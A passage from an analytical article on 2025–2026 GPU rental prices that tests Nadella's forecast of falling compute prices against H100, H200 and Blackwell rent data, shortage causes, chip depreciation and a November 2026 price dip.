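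Delay also makes the chips worse value. The Nscale and IREN contracts were for Nvidia's GB300 generation, and Microsoft received its first chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in July–September 2026. A GB300 that arrives a year late may already have newer competitors when it starts running, but Microsoft would still pay the rent it agreed to in 2025. Nadella had given much the same reason for the earlier pause.

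Cost probably matters too, since a neocloud's price includes its own profit. Microsoft also had a cheaper source of capacity, because in one quarter it got over 50% more work for its Copilot assistant from the same equipment. But cost alone is not a very convincing reason to drop a supplier during a shortage. If Microsoft can sell every GPU-hour, even expensive capacity is worth keeping as long as customers pay more for it than Microsoft does.

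The last explanation, oversupply, fits the evidence worst. Hood treated the late deliveries as a problem and was counting on further efficiency gains to make up for them, whereas a company with too much capacity would have welcomed the delay. It would also be odd for Microsoft to sign $132.5 billion of net new leases in the spring and have a surplus by the autumn, while Azure's growth was accelerating.

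The contracts run for about five years, so Microsoft has to consider rents in 2030 as well as in 2026. If it expects computing to be much cheaper by 2030, it might give up some capacity now, even in a shortage, to avoid years of overpaying. In that case, the review could support Nadella's forecast. But nothing Hood or Nadella told investors in October points to this motive, and late deliveries of ageing chips would be enough to prompt a review on their own.

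## What happened to GPU rental prices

GPU rental prices have mostly moved against Nadella's forecast. They fell for much of 2025, rose steeply in 2026 and showed the first signs of easing only in November 2026. The longest price record is for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. Renting one on a one-year contract cost about a fifth more in spring 2026 than in February 2025.

### Why price indexes disagree

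According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. The index gives larger rentals more weight. The median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers was $3.53 an hour.

Advertised rates are a poor guide to what customers pay, because most customers negotiate. The rates are also slow to change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how providers of on-demand computing keep a price for long periods and change it only when too many GPUs are idle or all of them are taken. In a shortage, GPUs may therefore all be rented out well before advertised rates rise.

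An index can also move because its sample changes. Suppose two providers advertise $2 and two advertise $4, for an average of $3. If the two cheaper providers sell out and take down their listings, the average rises to $4, even though no provider has raised its price.

Contract length matters most for testing the forecast. Most GPU rentals run for at least six months at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers and sellers each month what they pay or charge, and its one-year H100 contract price is the best single series for this test. The firm also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

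### Down in 2025, up in 2026

The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year prices are midpoints of the range it gives for each period. The composite combines contract prices with prices collected from cloud companies and gives hyperscalers the most weight.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – | – |
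| January–March 2024 | $2.80 | – | $5.78 |
| January–March 2025 | $1.95 | $2.70–3.00 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | sold out | – |

The one-year rental price fell 13% between the quarter of Nadella's forecast and October 2025, after falling 30% in the year before he spoke. Prices fell as he forecast, but the decline was slowing, which a growing glut would not produce.

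Over the next five months the price rose 38%. Carmen Li, founder of the price-data company Silicon Data, described the same fall and rise in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. She said rents for every chip fell in 2025, and then on-demand rents at neoclouds rose 15–20% from January 2026.

The composite hardly moved during that rise, probably because it relies heavily on the big clouds' prices, which change slowly. Since early 2025, the H100's rental price has fallen 22% according to the composite but risen 20% according to one-year contracts. The contract price is the better test of the forecast because it is closer to what customers pay for most of the capacity they rent.

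Rents rose further in the summer. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that Ornn, a trading platform for computing, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Such short-term prices fluctuate, and that peak probably didn't last, since the price recorded in October was $2.74. On 28 November the H100 was at $2.95 an hour on one index, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

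Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 23% more by April 2026 than on the day of the forecast, and there is no sign in later short-term prices that this increase has reversed. The hourly price is about the same as it was then, at $2.95, which is within the on-demand range of early 2025. Both results count against the forecast, because the chip is nearly two years older. Had the one-year price kept falling at its 2024 pace, it would have been about $1 an hour by late 2026.

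### How the shortage formed

SemiAnalysis traces the rise mainly to AI agents that write software. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later, largely because of demand for its coding tool, Claude Code. Agents work through many steps, and many may run at once, so they use far more computing than a person chatting with a model. Image and video generators also added to demand for GPUs, as did AI labs that had just raised money.

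Companies that already had GPUs then held on to them. Labs renewed their H100 contracts, in some cases at the rent they had agreed two or three years earlier. Many people had expected a glut of H100s as customers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. By March 2026, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) were completely sold out.

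New chips arrived too slowly to relieve the shortage. Customers had to wait until June or July for new Blackwell installations, and they had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Rising memory prices made the delays worse. Contract prices for some memory chips were heading toward four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators postponed or abandoned installations that no longer looked profitable, so less capacity reached the market.

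Power and buildings were also in short supply, as Nadella and Hood had both said of Microsoft. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines, which some data centers use to generate their own electricity, among the goods that AI demand had made more expensive. It doesn't estimate how much power and chips each contributed to the rise in GPU rental prices.

A modest shortage can produce a rise of this size when customers barely cut back as prices rise. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so higher rents deter few people. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, demand that outgrew supply by 10% would raise the rent by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.3), or 37%, which is about the increase between October and March. At the same elasticity, supply that outgrew demand by 10% would cut the rent by 27%.

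The market for shorter contracts is also small. Labs and hyperscalers take most new capacity on four- or five-year contracts, often for 50 MW or more, and everyone else bids for what remains. The one-year price therefore reflects how scarce spare GPUs are, not what Microsoft pays neoclouds in its five-year deals.

### Are companies writing off chips too slowly?

The recovery in old chips' rents counts against an accusation made in 2025 by Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. He said big technology companies were inflating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. If a company writes off a $30,000 chip evenly over six years, it records an expense of $5,000 a year, compared with $10,000 a year over three years. If the chip is worthless after three years, the six-year schedule overstates profit by $5,000 in each of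 those years and leaves a $15,000 loss for later.

Three years was clearly too short an estimate of the H100's useful life. In April 2026, the rental price on a one-year contract was still 79% of its level in the first half of 2023. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing contracts through 2028, by which time a chip installed in 2023 will have earned rent for about five years. Li's list of chips with rising rents even included the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

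This doesn't settle the argument about the chips companies are buying now. Old chips kept their value because new ones were scarce, and before the shortage, in October 2025, the H100's rent had fallen to 56% of its 2023 level. A glut in 2027 or 2028 would come when today's Blackwell chips were only in their second or third year, after companies had paid shortage prices for them. Whether Burry's claim is right therefore depends largely on whether Nadella's forecast is.

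### The price of computation

A newer chip can cost more per hour but less per calculation, because it does more calculations in that hour. The table compares rental prices on 28 November 2026 with the peak speeds Nvidia specifies. The speeds are for 16-bit precision, in which the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits, and don't include the doubling that Nvidia advertises for data containing many zeros.

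| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak operations per second | Cost per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 0.99 × 10^15 | $0.83 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 0.99 × 10^15 | $1.93 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $9.52 | 2.25 × 10^15 | $1.18 |

The H100, for example, can perform about 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so at $2.95 an hour, 10^18 operations cost $0.83. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast but rents for 3.2 times as much, so each operation costs 42% more. As recently as early September, when Ornn's prices were $3.28 for the H100 and $6.75 for the B200, the B200 was about 9% cheaper per operation.

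Which chip is cheaper depends on the precision a customer needs. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about 9 × 10^15 operations per second, which lowers its cost to $0.29. The H100's lowest precision is 8-bit, which runs at twice its 16-bit speed and costs $0.41, so the B200 is still the better buy for a customer whose model works well at 4 bits.

The H200 shows the limits of comparing GPU rental prices by peak speed. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but rents for more than twice as much, most likely because its memory is larger and faster. A GPU running a large model often has to wait for data from memory, so it doesn't reach its peak speed.

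AI users care about the cost of a good answer, which has fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. In *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙 quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that the cost of running models of equal quality was falling about 60-fold a year.

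GPU rents and the price of an AI answer can move in opposite directions because software and models improve. If the cost of an answer falls 13-fold while GPU rents rise by a fifth, each GPU-hour must be producing about 16 times as many answers. The gap between rents and answer prices widened in the autumn of 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the drop in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Nadella's forecast that "prices are going to come down" was therefore right for AI users but, up to November, wrong for GPU rents.

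### Rent for the building

Microsoft's data center leases depend on the rent per kilowatt of power. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that AI demand had also pushed up the price of colocation, meaning space with power and cooling in another company's data center. This claim doesn't include the size of the increase.

Even a large change in the building's rent would matter less to Microsoft than the price of chips. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 50 MW is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At a rent of, say, $200 per kilowatt per month, the building would cost about 57 cents per GPU-hour. The B300, a close relative of the GB300, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. Halving the building's rent would save Microsoft less than 30 cents per GPU-hour.

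### Did rents turn in November 2026?

In late November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and by then a major provider of rented AI computing, had cut its hourly price for small groups of Blackwell chips by 20–35%, from $15–15.50 to $10–12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. These details come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a Chinese news report.

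Part of this was SpaceX correcting its own high prices. Ornn put the B200 at $9.07 and the B300 at $10.87 that week, so the cut only brought SpaceX close to the market price. Small customers had been paying more than Anthropic and Google for the same chips, and now they paid about the same. SpaceX also had unusual reasons to cut prices early. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that either side can end SpaceX's contracts with 90 days' notice and that SpaceX expects a wave of new chips in 2027.

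But rents were falling elsewhere too. Ornn's prices had fallen 24% from their peak for the B300, 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200, all within about six weeks. In the week to 28 November, the H200 then rose 14.7% and the B200 4.7%, while the B300 fell again. SemiAnalysis's monthly survey, which is steadier, found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that this was the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts.

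SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply. An Nvidia programme was bringing more than 600 MW to market, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 GW without waiting for tenants. About 300 MW previously rented by foreign customers also needed new tenants because of new US export rules. Nadella had predicted that companies would build ahead of demand, but export rules were not part of his reasoning.

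Musk replied that only groups of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper and that some tightly connected clusters cost significantly more. He also said SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an incentive to say this because SpaceX rents out GPUs, and the average could rise just because SpaceX is renting out more of its best clusters. Still, he was also looking to rent already-running GB300s for SpaceX's own use, which suggests that immediately available capacity was still scarce.

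The evidence on demand is mixed. Figures from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, show its customers' spending on tokens growing 42% in July but less than 2% in October. By mid-November, spending was up 12% on a month earlier, with use up 27% and prices down. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say some AI startups may have rented too much. Subletting alone doesn't prove a surplus, since SemiAnalysis had seen tenants doing it with GPUs in March, at the height of the shortage.

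*SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩* (马, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis also lowered its forecast of world spending on AI chips in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion. The firm cited weaker demand and tighter financing, and warned of a possible chip surplus in the US. If builders cut back that much, less capacity will open in 2028, and any glut will be smaller.

The November fall therefore went beyond one provider cutting its prices, but it is too short and too limited to count as a market reversal. Even after its decline, Ornn's B200 price was 48% higher than in late August. A reversal would require several more months of falling contract prices, including for large clusters.

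Prices for later delivery give some idea of what tenants expect. SpaceX's price of $5 for an H200 in early 2027 was 23% below the market rent in November, but above the $4.56 that Ornn had recorded in early September. According to Silicon Data's figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the spot rent for a B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22% and that of a 24-month contract rose 14%. If the two contracts cost the same per hour in May, the second year of a 24-month contract signed in November effectively cost 6% more than the May price. That second year runs from late 2027 to late 2028, so tenants seem to have expected rents to fall back to about their May 2026 level in the years Nadella named, but not to collapse.
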